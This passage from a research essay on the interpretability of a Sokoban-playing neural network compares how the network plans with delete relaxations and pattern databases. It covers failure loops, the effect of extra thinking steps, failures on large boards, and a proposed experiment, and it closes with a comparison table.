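The best match is a level where the agent repeatedly pushes one box onto a target, removes it, and puts another box there. The agent gains nothing, because each removal cancels the reward for a placement. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the behaviour to Sussman's anomaly, a 1973 example with toy blocks. Block C sits on block A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. A planner that completes one goal before starting on the other has to undo its work.

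A delete relaxation would encourage the same loop. Suppose box 1 is on the target and box 2 is nearby. In the relaxed task, the target becomes clear once the player pushes box 1 off and steps away, but box 1 still counts as being on it. Box 2 can then be pushed onto the target too, so both boxes appear to be finished after a few actions. In the real level, box 1 is now off the target, so the relaxation would next encourage pushing box 2 off to make room for box 1.

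The loop could also occur because the network plans each box's route separately and both routes lead to the same target, or because it fails to find any route to the other target. Taufeeque and colleagues show the level but not the network's plan during the loop, so it is unclear which explanation is correct. They rarely observed such cases and report that the network usually handles dependencies between boxes correctly.

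Relaxation explains another failure less well. In the level described earlier where the agent blocks a second box from its target, six thinking steps are enough to prevent the mistake. A relaxation would overlook the blockage, but its estimate depends only on the board, so extra time can't change it once the rounds of calculation have finished. An unfinished plan better explains an error that disappears when the network gets more time.

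On medium-difficulty levels, six thinking steps had these effects:

| Result without thinking steps | Result with six | Share of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | Solved | 74.4% |
| Unsolved | Solved | 6.9% |
| Solved | Unsolved | 2.2% |
| Unsolved | Unsolved | 16.5% |

The last group is the best place to look for errors caused by a lasting simplification, although some of these levels may simply need more than six steps.

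Failures on very large boards have a different cause, which is that activations fade as a route grows. Neither a relaxation nor a pattern database leaves a box out of its estimate because the target is far away. But board size doesn't explain all of the network's failures. The network solved 221 of the 486 levels from a public collection that fit on a 10×10 board. It solved none of the 40 such levels in one set, Nabokosmos, even with up to 128 thinking steps. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's final layers with a small substitute for this test, which may account for part of the difficulty. They also found the sets with no solved levels hard to solve themselves.

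None of these papers sorts the failures by the kind of interaction the network missed, so nobody knows whether they cluster where a relaxation errs. The training-size boards are small enough to test this. For each lost level, an experimenter could compute h* after every move to find the push that made it infinite, then check whether h+ or a sum of single-box patterns stayed finite. The experimenter would also need to run this check on the losing pushes that the agent could have made but avoided. Relaxations fail to detect many dead ends, so a high share of undetected dead ends among the agent's mistakes would mean little if the share were just as high among the pushes it avoided.

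### The three methods side by side

In the network's column below, "shown" means that measurements or interventions support the entry, "suggested" means that it rests on selected examples or indirect evidence, and "untested" means that no published experiment addresses it. All entries for the two classical methods count as shown because they follow from the methods' definitions.

| | Delete relaxation | Pattern databases | Sokoban network |
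|---|---|---|---|
| State representation | A growing set of facts, in which a box can be on several squares | Exact values for some variables, with the rest left out | Planned moves for all boxes in shared channels (shown); no unified picture of future boards (suggested) |
| Interactions between boxes | Boxes obstruct each other at their starting squares, but not at squares they enter later | Included only for boxes in the same pattern | Redirects boxes that share a target (suggested); chooses the cheapest overall assignment (untested) |
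| Order of events | An action must follow those that make it possible, but can't spoil a later one | Exact within a pattern, but not between separate patterns | Keeps near and distant pushes over one square apart (shown); orders several distant pushes (untested) |
| Dead ends | Detects a box stuck in a corner, but misses many that depend on what a push blocks | Detects those that are visible from the pattern's variables alone | Avoids obvious dead ends and routes the player can't carry out (suggested); misses the same ones as a relaxation (untested) |
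| Stored or computed knowledge | Computes each estimate from the task's rules and the current state | Computes a table in advance and looks up each estimate | Stores rules for extending routes in its weights and builds the routes for each level (shown) |
| How a choice is made | A search compares estimates for different states | A search compares estimates for different states | Planned directions suppress one another at each square (shown); route length plays no direct part (suggested) |
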